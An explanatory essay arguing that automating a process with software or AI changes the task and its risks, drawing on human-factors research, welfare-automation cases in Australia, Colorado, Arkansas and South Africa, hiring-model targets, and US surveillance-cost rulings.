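# When Replacing a Process with AI Changes the Task

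## The assumption that an automated task stays the same

Organisations tend to automate work one task at a time. A benefits agency that paid officers to compare claimants' declared earnings with employers' records buys software to make the comparison. A company that paid recruiters to read job applications buys a screening product. Somebody approved the old process, perhaps years earlier. A lawyer confirmed that the agency had the power to make the comparison, a privacy officer looked at the records involved, and a manager signed off the procedure. When the software arrives, people can easily assume that those approvals still hold, because the agency is still checking earnings and the company is still screening applicants.

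People who make this assumption reason that the new system performs the same function as the baseline process, so it has the same purpose and therefore the same risk profile. They conclude that nothing relevant has changed and that the old approvals remain valid. The baseline process is the way people did the task before the replacement, including its informal checks and its limits. The risk profile covers how many people the process can harm, how badly, how often, which people, and how likely somebody is to catch the harm in time.

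The word "function" causes most of the problem because it can leave out scale. "Checks claimants' earnings" describes both an officer who handles forty files a week and a program that goes through every claim in the country overnight. Whoever approved the officer's work may have been relying on the number of files staying that small.

### Why people make it, and its best case

The Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, observes that an overburdened government workforce has understandable incentives to adopt technology that improves service and cuts waiting times. A fresh review delays both benefits, so officials have a motive to skip it. Business buyers have a similar motive. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson describes "plug-and-play automation", in which a firm substitutes a machine for each task a person now does and so avoids more radical changes to its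 processes. He considers this a poor use of the technology. In his example, reading mammograms is one of twenty-seven tasks in a radiologist's job, and a machine that reads them well leaves other tasks, such as comforting patients and coordinating care plans, still to be done.

The order in which organisations make decisions reinforces the assumption. For *Disentangling Innovation Practices in Automation-Adopting Organizations*, Gomez-Beldarrain, Alfrink and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who select and test automation at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, where projects include boarding bridges and autonomous wheelchairs. These practitioners put full automation and on-site trials of the technology first, and left questions about workers and processes until later. Anyone who works in that order chooses a system before asking how it changes the job. Nine interviews at one airport are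 weak evidence about organisations in general.

Sometimes a system is designed to keep an old approval valid. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, recall the Boeing 737 MAX, whose manufacturer insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no extra training to fly it. For certification purposes, Boeing had added software to compensate for the differences between the MAX and its predecessors, but nobody told the pilots and airlines, who most needed to know, that the software existed. In two fatal accidents it took control and forced the aircraft into a dive. The software was not AI and replaced no employee, but an organization that replaces a process with AI can have the same incentive to claim that the task is unchanged, because the claim avoids a review.

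Courts have a better reason to assume that an automated task stays the same, because law usually regulates what people do, whatever tool they use. This is the strongest argument for the assumption. In the European Union, the guiding principle of technology neutrality holds that legislation should address the effects or functions of technologies and favour none of them, according to *Technology neutrality as a way to future-proof regulation*. American lawyers speak of "generally applicable" law, which LawAI explains as law that, at a minimum, does not single out AI. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that US regulators applied existing rules to predictive systems in employment, credit, housing and public benefits for years before ChatGPT appeared. The Cato Institute, which favours light regulation, cites a notice from FINRA, the body that oversees American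 brokerages, which created no new duties and referred firms to the technology-neutral rules they already had.

The hiring case *Mobley v. Workday* shows the purpose of the principle. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that he had been rejected for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Workday replied that it was a software vendor and that federal discrimination law did not cover it. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the main federal claims proceed. She wrote in *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) that courts look at the function an employer delegates, "not the manner in which the agent carries out the delegated function". Otherwise an employer could escape the law by having a program reject applicants.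 She was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she took Mobley's allegations as true and did not rule on whether the software discriminated. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported in June that the company still had claims to answer.

This argument is strong, but it supports a different conclusion. Judge Lin reasoned that an existing duty still applies when software performs the same function as a person. That doesn't justify an organisation in skipping a review, which means using sameness of function to avoid a new duty. A recruiter's duty not to discriminate can apply unchanged when software takes over the work, while the evidence that the recruiter was meeting that duty becomes worthless. Judge Lin also didn't treat all software alike. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and drops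 everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's vendor is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools did take part.

Technology neutrality also concerns "effects or functions", but a system's effects can change while its function stays the same. For example, Chichet, in *AI in UK Public Services*, describes a system that speeds up case processing but makes explanation, appeal or correction harder to obtain. Chichet argues that nobody can treat such a system as a routine administrative change. Legislators sometimes lean toward the opposite view, as in the EU AI Act's exemption for systems that perform only a narrow procedural task.

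### The substitution myth

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, argued about a version of this assumption long before companies sold AI to recruiters. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), written by Fitts and nine other psychologists, set out a research programme for American air traffic control. It included a list of eleven statements about what people and machines each do better, which *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints in full. According to the list, people were better at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after long periods, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Machines were better at quick and precise responses, routine repetition, storing information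 briefly and then erasing it, deduction and computation, and doing many things at once.

Read literally, the list is a procedure for assigning each function to whichever performs it better, a person or a machine. That works only if a function can be moved from a person's job to a machine without changing anything around it. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* (the acronym stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"), denied that it can. They argued that the real effects of automation are qualitative, because it transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. A tally of who does what therefore misses the change. The opposite belief is called the substitution myth, a term that de Winter and Dodou trace to a 1997 work by Sarter and colleagues. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (Shukla, Bui and colleagues,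 2025) applies the term to designers' use of generative AI and describes the myth as the idea that technology can take over human functions and improve a system's output without fundamentally altering the system.

Automation changed the work of airline crews as well as reducing their number. In the early jet age, a VC10 left Heathrow with a captain, a first officer, a flight engineer and a navigator, according to Open University Business School's *Flight Deck to Desktop*. Computers took over most of the crew's duties within two decades, and by the early 1990s European regulators accepted crews of two. Those two had new work to do, including diagnosing autopilot modes, cross-checking computer outputs and recovering from rare failures. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) concluded from a series of studies that pilots' difficulties with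 such work were more than separate glitches, and they found the same patterns among doctors using computer-based systems in critical care.

Some of the new work is supervision. When an organisation automates a task, somebody has to check that the machine is working properly, and *Detecting Occurrences of the “Substitution Myth”* builds this point into a template for engineers. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noted that designers automate because they think the machine is more reliable than the operator, yet they then ask the operator to monitor the machine. Other new work is making the machine usable. Hollnagel and Dekker describe anaesthetic teams who received new equipment for monitoring patients on heart bypass. Before each operation, the teams had to label channels, zero the sensors and rearrange the display into what they came to call the "normal" screen, which let them follow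 rapid changes in blood pressure.

Hollnagel and Dekker use such cases to distinguish work-as-imagined, the job as planners and managers suppose it to be, from work-as-done. An approval normally refers to a written procedure, which is work-as-imagined, and a software specification often starts from the same document. An unwritten part of the baseline process, such as an officer's habit of telephoning before sending a demand, can therefore disappear without anyone deciding to remove it.

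De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list as a good approximation of what organisations automate, and argue that its critics don't tell engineers explicitly whether to automate a given function. They add that the 1951 report anticipated much of the later criticism. It urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when they failed, and warned that pilots who relied on the autopilot might lose skill in manual control. (In 1962, Fitts himself called the list "trivial and somewhat misleading".) Their defence seems right but incomplete. Somebody must decide which tasks to automate, and comparing the performance of people and machines is a sensible place to begin. But even if the list predicts well which tasks will move to machines, that is not evidence that the resulting process is the one somebody approved.

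The evidence also comes mostly from cockpits, control rooms and operating theatres, where trained people work beside the machine and can often see when something is wrong. A benefits claimant usually can't. So the research gives good reason to look for changes in the work of a welfare office, but it doesn't show how much harm those changes do.

### One earnings check, automated three ways

How the work changes depends a good deal on the kind of software. Suppose a claimant declared $900 in earnings for March, but the employer's records show $1,150. In the baseline process, an officer notices the gap, makes a phone call, learns that the employer paid for a late February shift in March, and closes the file.

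In rule-based automation, software follows instructions written by people and gives the same output for the same input. A programmer might write a rule that sends a debt notice whenever an employer reports over $100 more income for a month than the claimant declared. Every claimant with a $250 gap then gets a notice, whether or not a late shift explains it. Even if the rule is bad, a lawyer can read it and compare it with the statute. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which calculated welfare debts from averaged income, was rule-based.

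A machine-learning model estimates an answer from patterns in past data. The agency trains it on several years of files, each marked with the officer's finding, and the model then gives every new claim a score. Staff choose a cut-off and pursue the claims above it. Our claimant's score may be high because she has three employers and moved house last year, although no official chose those facts as criteria. The officers' findings are also only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the agency wants to know, which is whether it overpaid. If officers used to examine some claimants more closely than others, the model's scores will reproduce that pattern.

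General-purpose AI, usually built on a large language model, can do many different tasks from written instructions. A manager types a paragraph asking it to read the file and the claimant's letters and draft a decision. The draft may well take into account the letter about the late shift, which the $100 rule would ignore. But the draft can differ from one run to the next, or after somebody rewords the paragraph. The manager could also add a sentence asking the model to assess whether the claimant sounds truthful, which is a different task, without buying or retraining anything.

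"We automated the earnings check" accurately describes all three kinds of software. Several of the best-documented failures in welfare involve rule-based automation, so applying them to AI requires care. The lessons about volume and lost checks also apply to the other kinds of software. However, an agency that moves to a model may lose a readable rule that gives the same answer every time.

### Counting wrongful harm

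Any of these systems can make two kinds of error. A false positive is flagging a claimant whom the agency paid correctly, and a false negative is failing to flag one whom it overpaid. If 100 of 1,000 claims involve a real overpayment, and the system flags 80 of those along with 45 of the 900 correct claims, it produces 45 false positives and 20 false negatives. It is then wrong in 6.5% of cases and flags 5% of correctly paid claimants, but 36% of the people it flags (45 of 125) owe nothing. People call each of these percentages "the error rate", so a claim that the error rate has not changed means little unless the reader knows which one is meant.

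Which error hurts the individual depends on what the system looks for. In a hiring screen that flags promising applicants, the wronged person is a false negative. It is therefore simpler to count wrongful adverse results, meaning decisions that go against someone and should not have. A simple identity then connects them to harm:

**expected wrongful harm = number of cases × rate of wrongful adverse results × share not caught in time × severity**

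This is true by definition, because the rate is per case handled and severity is the average over the wrongful results that nobody catches in time. It predicts nothing. It also treats mistakes caught in time as harmless, although getting a debt notice withdrawn can take someone a week. It is useful for showing how little of the total the error rate determines. The figures below are invented.

| | Baseline process | After the replacement |
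|---|---|---|
| Cases a year | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Rate of wrongful debt notices | 3% | 3% |
| Wrongful notices | 60 | 3,000 |
| Share not caught in time | 10% | 50% |
| Wrongful notices that stand | 6 | 1,500 |
| Severity of each | $500 | $500 |
| Expected wrongful harm | $3,000 | $750,000 |

The error rate is the same in both columns, but the harm is 250 times greater because volume rose by a factor of 50 and weaker checks multiplied the harm by another five. Halving the error rate would still leave $375,000 in harm. To bring the harm back to $3,000 through accuracy alone, the agency would need an error rate of 0.012%, or twelve wrongful notices in 100,000 cases. Police forces that adopt live facial recognition increase the number of cases in much the same way. The factors can also affect one another. If the appeals staff stays the same size while notices multiply, the share of wrongful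 notices caught in time will probably fall.

The identity has no term for benefits, and an agency that handles fifty times as many cases also finds many more real overpayments. Expected harm per case rises only from $1.50 to $7.50, all of it because of the weaker checks. It is reasonable to weigh both points when deciding whether the system is worth having. But the old approval still does not cover the new system, because it was given to a process that left about six people a year with a debt they did not owe. A replacement can also reduce expected harm. With 2,000 cases, the old checks intact and half the error rate, it drops to $1,500.

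The identity also has no term for who bears the harm. The 1,500 people may be representative of claimants, or most of them may have irregular hours and several employers. An average severity of $500 doesn't show whether a person paid from savings or missed the rent.

The total also doesn't reflect what the check is used for. Suppose the agency starts using the earnings check to pick claimants for fraud investigation, with the same number of cases, the same error rate and the same share of errors caught in time. If the average severity also happened to stay at $500, the total would stay the same, even though nobody had approved the new use.

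## How rules and judgement change when they are put into code

The law probably contains nothing like the $100 rule in the earnings check, so somebody had to invent it. Suppose the statute lets the agency recover benefits from claimants who failed to declare earnings, and the staff manual tells officers to pursue a gap unless the claimant has a reasonable explanation. An officer can apply these rules for years without deciding exactly what they mean, but a programmer has to decide before the system processes its first case.

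The programmer first finds that "earnings for March" is ambiguous. The claimant with the late February shift declared the right amount if it means wages for work done in March, but $250 too little if it means wages paid in March. She then has to fill gaps in the text. Neither sentence gives a minimum debt, so she picks $100, perhaps because smaller debts cost more to collect than they bring in. Robodebt's designers filled a gap in their data by assuming that a claimant's yearly income had arrived in equal fortnightly amounts.

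Exceptions are harder to code because the database has no field for "a reasonable explanation". The programmer can drop the exception or replace it with a fixed list, such as late payments that the employer has marked with a particular code. Any explanation not on the list is then ignored. Once the agency switches the program on, the programmer's choices apply to every claimant. An officer who misread the manual got only her own forty files wrong, and a colleague might have read it correctly.

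A rule can change when it is put into code even if the programmer makes no mistake. A program that compares two numbers needs somebody to choose them, and people would have called those choices policy if a minister had announced them.

### Where the discretion goes

Discretion is an official's or recruiter's freedom to judge how a rule applies to a particular case. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers changed it, using the Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines as examples. At first officials still decided cases, but the screens they filled in narrowed their options. Later the computer handled ordinary cases from start to finish, and the remaining staff designed the system, maintained it or answered questions from the public. Bovens and Zouridis concluded that discretion had moved from front-line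 officials to the people who turned legislation into software.

Automation moves much of an officer's discretion to a designer rather than removing it. The officer decides one case with the file in front of her, while the designer decides all cases in advance without seeing any of them. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) point out in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that programmers must make every decision about context beforehand. The process therefore loses the officer's ability to respond to a fact that nobody foresaw.

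The American law professor Danielle Citron made the legal objection in *Technological Due Process* (2008). An American agency that changes a rule affecting the public normally has to publish the proposal and invite comments, but programmers who alter a rule while coding it do neither, and claimants, legislators and judges seldom read the code. Citron's main example is Colorado, where programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system between 2004 and 2007. One of them applied income and asset limits that no law authorised, so the state denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast and cervical cancer.

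A lawyer could compare Colorado's code with the statute and show that the code was wrong. That check is much less useful when the law permits several readings and the programmer has picked one of them.

### Fifty-two versions of a speed limit

A speed limit should be one of the easiest laws to code, because it is already a number. In many places speeding is also a strict liability offence, which means that nobody has to prove what the driver knew or intended, as Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* explains. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues tested how easy it is to code in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). They used a sensor to record a car's speed over an hour-long commute, then gave the data and the speed limits to 52 programmers. Each programmer, working alone, wrote a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets.

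The researchers asked one group to follow the letter of the law and another to follow its intent. They gave a third group a detailed written specification that had gone through legal review. For the same drive, the results ranged from no tickets to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit.

Two choices explain much of why the totals could differ so widely. One is whether to ticket every excess or forgive small ones, as Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) describes. The other is what counts as a single offence. A police officer with a speed gun takes one reading and writes one ticket, but a sensor produces a continuous stream of readings. The researchers asked in Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) whether each reading should be a separate offence or a run of them should be one. If a sensor records once a second and a driver spends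 two minutes at three miles an hour over the limit, the driver gets 120 tickets, one ticket or none, depending on the programmer.

The full range overstates how much programmers disagree, because the researchers deliberately gave them different instructions. The programmers also had no legal training, and a real agency would presumably notice a program that issued hundreds of tickets for one commute. The group with the specification provides better evidence. Its programs agreed more closely with one another but still differed, even though the programmers all had the same data, the same law and instructions that lawyers had checked. The exact counts are weak evidence because they come from a single drive.

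Robohub reports that when the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no. The other said she would if she could build in a secret exception for herself. The researchers took the results as a warning against leaving outside contractors to code the law, because small details turned out to need a decision from someone with the authority to make rules. Someone had to make such a decision for real red-light cameras, which often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, according to Hartzog and colleagues.

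### Care hours in Arkansas and Australia

The Arkansas Department of Human Services pays for people with disabilities to have help at home with daily tasks such as dressing and bathing. Its nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed using their own judgement rather than a fixed rule. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the department took away this discretion in 2016 and began to use an algorithm. The rule-based system, called Resource Utilization Groups, sorted people into groups according to their assessment answers and tied each group to an amount of care.

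Several people with severe physical disabilities sued, alleging that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43%. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the department from reducing their hours, agreeing that they were likely to win and faced irreparable harm. In May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, ruled that the department had not given adequate public notice before adopting rules that allowed the formula, and he barred the department from using it until it properly adopted such rules, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018).

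The ruling matters here because the department was still deciding how much home care disabled people should get, as it had before. It had changed how it decided, and that was enough to require public notice. However, Griffen's ruling was about procedure. It did not establish that the formula gave people too few hours, or that a state may not use a formula for this purpose.

The department also got round the ruling, which concerned a lack of notice, easily. Within the week it had an emergency rule authorising the algorithm. Arkansas law allows an agency to adopt such a rule without public notice when it faces "imminent peril". Griffen held the department in contempt, as Davis reported in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court overturned that finding by five votes to two, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, because it considered that the emergency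 rule complied with his order.

By then the department could not easily go back to the nurses. Officials said that Griffen's rulings, combined with federal guidance, had left them unable to enrol people or regularly assess the 8,800 already in the programme. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported a backlog of 870 applications, with another 1,360 people due for their annual assessment. An organisation that replaces its staff's judgement may have no working process left if a court blocks the replacement.

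Australia appears to have gone further in aged care. Assessors enter an older person's details into the government's Integrated Assessment Tool, and a program calculates the level of support. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, wrote in The New Daily's *We said ‘never again’ after Robodebt* in April 2026 that assessors cannot change the result. She wrote that a tribunal reviewing the result can only order another assessment, after which the program calculates the result again. The agency that runs disability insurance was considering a similar arrangement.

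Chaney is campaigning for a law on automated decisions, and her article gives no figures on how often the program gets the level of support wrong. If Chaney's description is right, the assessor uses her judgement only in choosing which answers to enter, such as when she decides whether a man who can dress himself only on good days counts as able to dress. An assessor who thinks the resulting package is too small cannot record her disagreement in the system, so she may be tempted to adjust the answers until the program produces the package she had in mind. The record would then be less accurate than if she had been able to state her disagreement.

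### What counted as income in South Africa

The South African dispute is largely about what counts as "income". In May 2020 the government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant, then R350 a month and now R370 (about $23), for adults without the means to support themselves. Under the regulations, a person has insufficient means if her income or financial support does not exceed a threshold, which has been R624 a month since August 2022. The regulations did not make clear which kinds of money counted, so in practice this was decided by how the automated check worked. The social security agency, SASSA, checked with banks how much money had reached an applicant's account that month and treated all of it as income.

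The legal scholar Mark Gaffley notes in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that a deposit might be a temporary loan or money received on someone else's behalf. If a woman's brother sends her R700 to buy their mother's medicine, the money puts her over the threshold for the month, although she has no more to live on than before. SASSA handles its other grants differently. For instance, applicants for the child support grant can declare their income in a sworn affidavit, and SASSA may then ask for documents such as three months of bank statements, according to the Institute for Economic Justice in GroundUp's *Can the SRD grant court order be implemented?*.

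The think tank Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Leonard Twala ruled for them on most points. He declared that income means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, and that financial support means regular money the person has a legal right to. He struck down the regulation behind the bank check, as well as the check against government databases, which both sides accepted were unreliable because officials did not keep them up to date. On appeal, the two groups put the databases' rate of wrongful exclusion at 33%, according to *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026).

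Twala did allow SASSA to keep asking applicants how much money they had received in the past month, including gifts. In his view, officials could collect that information as long as they counted only actual income. He objected to a check that ignored why the money had arrived.

The National Treasury defended the bank check as the most reliable proof of means available for a grant on this scale. Twala accepted that paying millions of people creates a large risk of abuse, but found that the government kept the check to reduce the number of recipients and the cost. On that finding, the wide meaning of income was deliberate, unlike Colorado's 900 rules, which were programmers' mistakes. Government lawyers had estimated that a narrower meaning would cost up to R60 billion a year, so choosing the definition was a policy decision, regardless of who wrote it into the software.

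It is less clear how many people the check excluded. When new regulations took effect in April 2022, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million in a month. Gaffley's article for Wits University attributes the decline in recipients to the updated digital process, but the same regulations cut the income threshold from R595 to R350. Applications fell too, from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, and about 69% were approved in each month. Most of the drop in approvals came from fewer people applying, which suggests that the lower threshold and the new requirement to apply online contributed at least as much as the vetting of bank accounts.

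The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the Treasury warned that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to Damons in *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (2026). The Supreme Court of Appeal reserved judgment and had not ruled three months later, when about eight million people were receiving the grant. The social development department told parliament that it could not finalise a permanent income support policy until the court ruled, as Damons reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (2026).

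### Choosing what a model predicts

Everyone in these cases could at least argue about a rule. With a machine-learning model, somebody must also choose what the model should predict, which data scientists call the target. In practice, the target is a column in a table of past cases, and the model learns to estimate that column's value for a new case.

A company may want software to pick out applicants who will work well, but its data has no column for "works well". It may have columns showing whether a recruiter interviewed each applicant, whether the company made an offer, how a manager rated those who joined and whether they stayed a year. Each is only a proxy for good work, and each would produce a different model. A model that predicts who stays a year may favour people with few other options. A model that predicts managers' ratings reflects the managers' preferences as well as the employees'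 merits.

Past hiring decisions are the most convenient target for a screening model to predict, since the company has one for every applicant. But a model trained on them learns to predict whom the company would choose. If recruiters used to prefer graduates of two universities, the model will match past decisions more closely by scoring those graduates highly. It could match the recruiters' decisions 95% of the time and still be no better than they were at finding good employees. More data of the same kind won't help, because the company never learned how the people it rejected would have performed. When many employers buy the same screening tool, a single vendor may choose the target for all of them.

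In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan (2023) make seven objections to predictive optimization, which they define as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making decisions about that person based on the prediction. One objection is the mismatch between what the system predicts and what the decision-maker cares about. For example, a court deciding whether to release a defendant wants to know whether he will commit a crime, but police records show arrests, which also depend on where officers patrol. Wang and colleagues think that better engineering of an individual system cannot remove these objections, so developers should have to justify using the approach at all.

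That seems too strong a claim about the choice of target, because targets vary a great deal in how closely they match what an organisation wants to know. If a court wants to know whether a defendant will turn up to a hearing, its attendance records are a close measure. Recruiters also rely on proxies, often worse ones. But a recruiter who normally prefers applicants with unbroken careers can overlook a career break when the cover letter explains it. Once a company has trained a model on the wrong target, nobody makes that correction unless the company has arranged for someone to do so.

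Even with the target fixed, a designer's decisions can change who gets an interview. Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman showed this in *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), using records of applications for professional jobs at a large American company. They built one model in the ordinary way, ranking applicants by their predicted chance of success. They built another that also gave credit for uncertainty:

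**score = predicted chance of success + weight × uncertainty of the prediction**

Suppose the company has hired many people like Ana, and the model gives her a 30% chance with an uncertainty of 2 points. It has seen few applicants like Ben, so it gives him 25% with an uncertainty of 10 points. The ordinary model ranks Ana first. The other model, with a weight of one, adds the full uncertainty as a bonus, so Ana scores 32 and Ben 35, and the company interviews Ben. Whatever the result, the company learns more about applicants like him, which reduces the uncertainty and therefore their bonus. Li, Raymond and Bergman call this exploration, and they argue that a firm which only picks from groups with a proven record never finds out whether it is missing good applicants from other groups.

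Both models picked applicants who were more likely to be hired than those the company's screeners picked. But the ordinary model selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the screeners did, while the exploring model selected more. An executive told only that "the model improves our hiring rate" would have had no reason to ask which model the company had bought.

In this study, however, an applicant counted as a success if the company hired them after an interview. The better model was therefore still predicting whom the company would choose, and the results provide little evidence about who did the job well. The researchers also used past records, so they had to estimate what would have happened with applicants the company had never interviewed.

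General-purpose AI lets an organisation avoid some of these choices, or appear to. A manager can copy "unless the claimant has a reasonable explanation" into the instructions, which preserves the exception and is an advantage over the fixed list. But nobody at the agency has decided what makes an explanation reasonable. The model supplies an answer each time it reads a file, and that answer may change when the supplier updates the model, with no edit to the agency's instructions for a reviewer to find.

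### The case for writing judgement down

Officials' discretion doesn't always benefit the people who depend on it. The officer who telephones one claimant about a late shift may not telephone the next, and neither claimant will know why. In *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024), Mökander and Schroeder discuss Sparks and Jayaram's *Rule by Automation* (2022), which argues that automating such officials' work makes people less dependent on the arbitrary will of others and deserves support for the same reasons as the rule of law. Even Hartzog and colleagues, who want to preserve some human inefficiency in law enforcement, accept that more consistent decisions can reduce the harm from biased enforcement.

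Mökander and Schroeder argue that automation can help democracy because officials who want a computer to pursue a policy have to state its aims explicitly, and the public can then debate them. The South African case partly supports this. Because the bank check applied one definition of income to everyone, the applicants could identify it and a judge could reject it in one sentence. If a thousand officials had each applied their own definition, no single ruling could have covered them all. A corrected definition also takes effect for every applicant at once, whereas retraining a thousand officials takes years and doesn't always work.

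But putting a rule into code makes it visible only to people who can see the code. In Arkansas the judge found that the public had not had adequate notice of the formula, and the matter came before him only because people facing cuts to their care sued. Consistency is also worth less when the rule leaves out something important. A program that counts every deposit treats a woman who earns R700 the same as a woman holding R700 for her mother's medicine.

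An agency can get much of the benefit before the code binds anyone. It could have officers decide a few hundred cases in the usual way, run the coded rule on the same files, and review each disagreement. Some will come from an officer's whim, and others from exceptions that officers had applied for years without writing them down.

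## What changes when a task can be repeated at almost no cost

Even if that comparison showed that the agency's program agrees with its officers on every file, the agency would still have changed the process, because the program checks every claim. The original approval didn't limit the number of files because the size of the staff already did.

The American legal scholar Harry Surden calls limits of this kind latent structural constraints. Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, starts from the observation that law is only one of the things that restrain people, along with prices, social norms and physical obstacles. Some obstacles are deliberate, such as a fence. Latent ones are the trouble and expense that an activity happens to involve given the technology of the day. Passers-by can't see into a closed bag, so no legislature has had to forbid them to look. In 2007 it cost too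 much to sequence strangers' DNA and find out which diseases they were likely to get, which protected people whether or not a statute did.

One of his examples is the paper records of American courts, which were open to the public and often contained social security numbers and details of people's finances. To find such details, somebody had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the files and read through thousands of pages. A determined person could do this to one neighbour but not to a whole town. When courts put searchable records on public websites, the people named in them lost most of their protection, even though the documents had already been public.

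Surden calls this a rights-shift and compares it to the repeal of a privacy law. A legislature would have to vote to repeal such a law, and everyone would know that people had lost a right. When a cost disappears, people can lose the same protection without a vote. The loss also tends to be abrupt. A speed limit deters only some drivers, but a prohibitive cost stops nearly everyone, and all of that protection disappears when the cost falls.

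The loss of a practical limit does not always mean the loss of a right. Surden leaves it to policymakers to decide whether people should be protected from searches of court records. He also points out that practical limits block useful and harmful activities alike. The effort of reading paper files held back historians as well as identity thieves. He advises asking whether lawmakers would have wanted a rule if that effort had not made one unnecessary, and then writing a rule that blocks only the harmful uses. An old approval raises the same question of whether the manager who signed it would have wanted a limit on volume if the number of staff had not already imposed one.

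### The price of following a car

Without figures, Surden's argument can't show how far a cost has fallen. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated how much American federal agents would spend to secretly follow one suspect.

| Method | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents in five cars | $275 | $184,800 |
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $168,000 |
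| Two agents in one car, following a radio beeper | $105.30 | $70,760 |
| Phone location from T-Mobile | $4.17 | $2,800 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from Sprint | $0.04 | $30 |

Nearly all the cost is wages, at $50 an hour per agent. A beeper sends a signal that agents can detect from a few miles away, so they need fewer cars, but two agents must still be on duty day and night. A GPS device takes two agents an hour to fit and an hour to remove, which costs $200, and the tracking subscription adds $40. Bankston and Soltani leave out the cost of equipment and the time agents spend studying the data. The GPS figure is therefore too low for a real investigation, although an agent would have to study the data for about 3,700 hours before the total matched the cost of using five cars.

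In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the US Supreme Court considered a case in which police had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and recorded its movements on public roads for 28 days. All nine justices held that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. The Court could have reasoned that the police were still doing a task it had already allowed. In the 1980s it had let officers follow a car with a beeper, on the principle that drivers on public roads can't expect their movements to be private.

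The justices disagreed about why. The majority opinion relied on the physical act of attaching the device. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, thought the long monitoring was the problem, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who had joined the majority, agreed with him on that point. Before computers, Alito wrote, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Four weeks of constant watching would have required a large team and several vehicles, so police would have done it only in an unusually important case. He declined to say exactly when tracking becomes too long, but he said four weeks was past that point.

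A majority adopted much of this reasoning in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's location records from his phone company without a warrant. The Court ruled 5–4 that obtaining a week or more of such records is a search, for which police generally need a warrant. Chief Justice John Roberts repeated Alito's point about cost and noted that the government could now get the records for almost nothing. He described the decision as narrow and wrote that it did not call into question ordinary tools such as security cameras.

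Between the two cases, Bankston and Soltani proposed a rule of thumb that courts should treat a new technique as an invasion of privacy restricted by the Fourth Amendment if it costs a tenth as much as the old one or less. The rule leaves beepers unrestricted because five cars cost only about 2.6 times as much as a beeper, but it restricts GPS because a beeper costs nearly 300 times as much as GPS. The rule fits the Court's decisions partly because Bankston and Soltani derived it from them, and they admit that ten is a somewhat arbitrary number. They also face an objection the Supreme Court raised in 1983, that efficient policing is not unconstitutional just because it is efficient. They answer that efficiency is welcome but that a radical increase in police power needs new legal limits.

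That answer seems right, but the rule has a gap because it compares each technique only with the previous generation. Two successive techniques, each five times cheaper than the last, would both pass, although together they cut the cost by a factor of 25. An organisation that automates one step of a process each year could change the process a great deal without ever crossing the rule's threshold.

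*Jones* and *Carpenter* are probably the clearest judicial rejections of the idea that a cheaper way of doing a task is legally the same as the original. But both cases concern the detailed tracking of one suspect. Cheap technology also lets police examine a great many people briefly, and American cases have settled less about that practice. Bankston and Soltani quote the appeals judge Richard Posner, who thought it was too early to accept mass tracking of vehicles as merely an efficient alternative to hiring ten million more police officers.

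### A photograph and a watchlist

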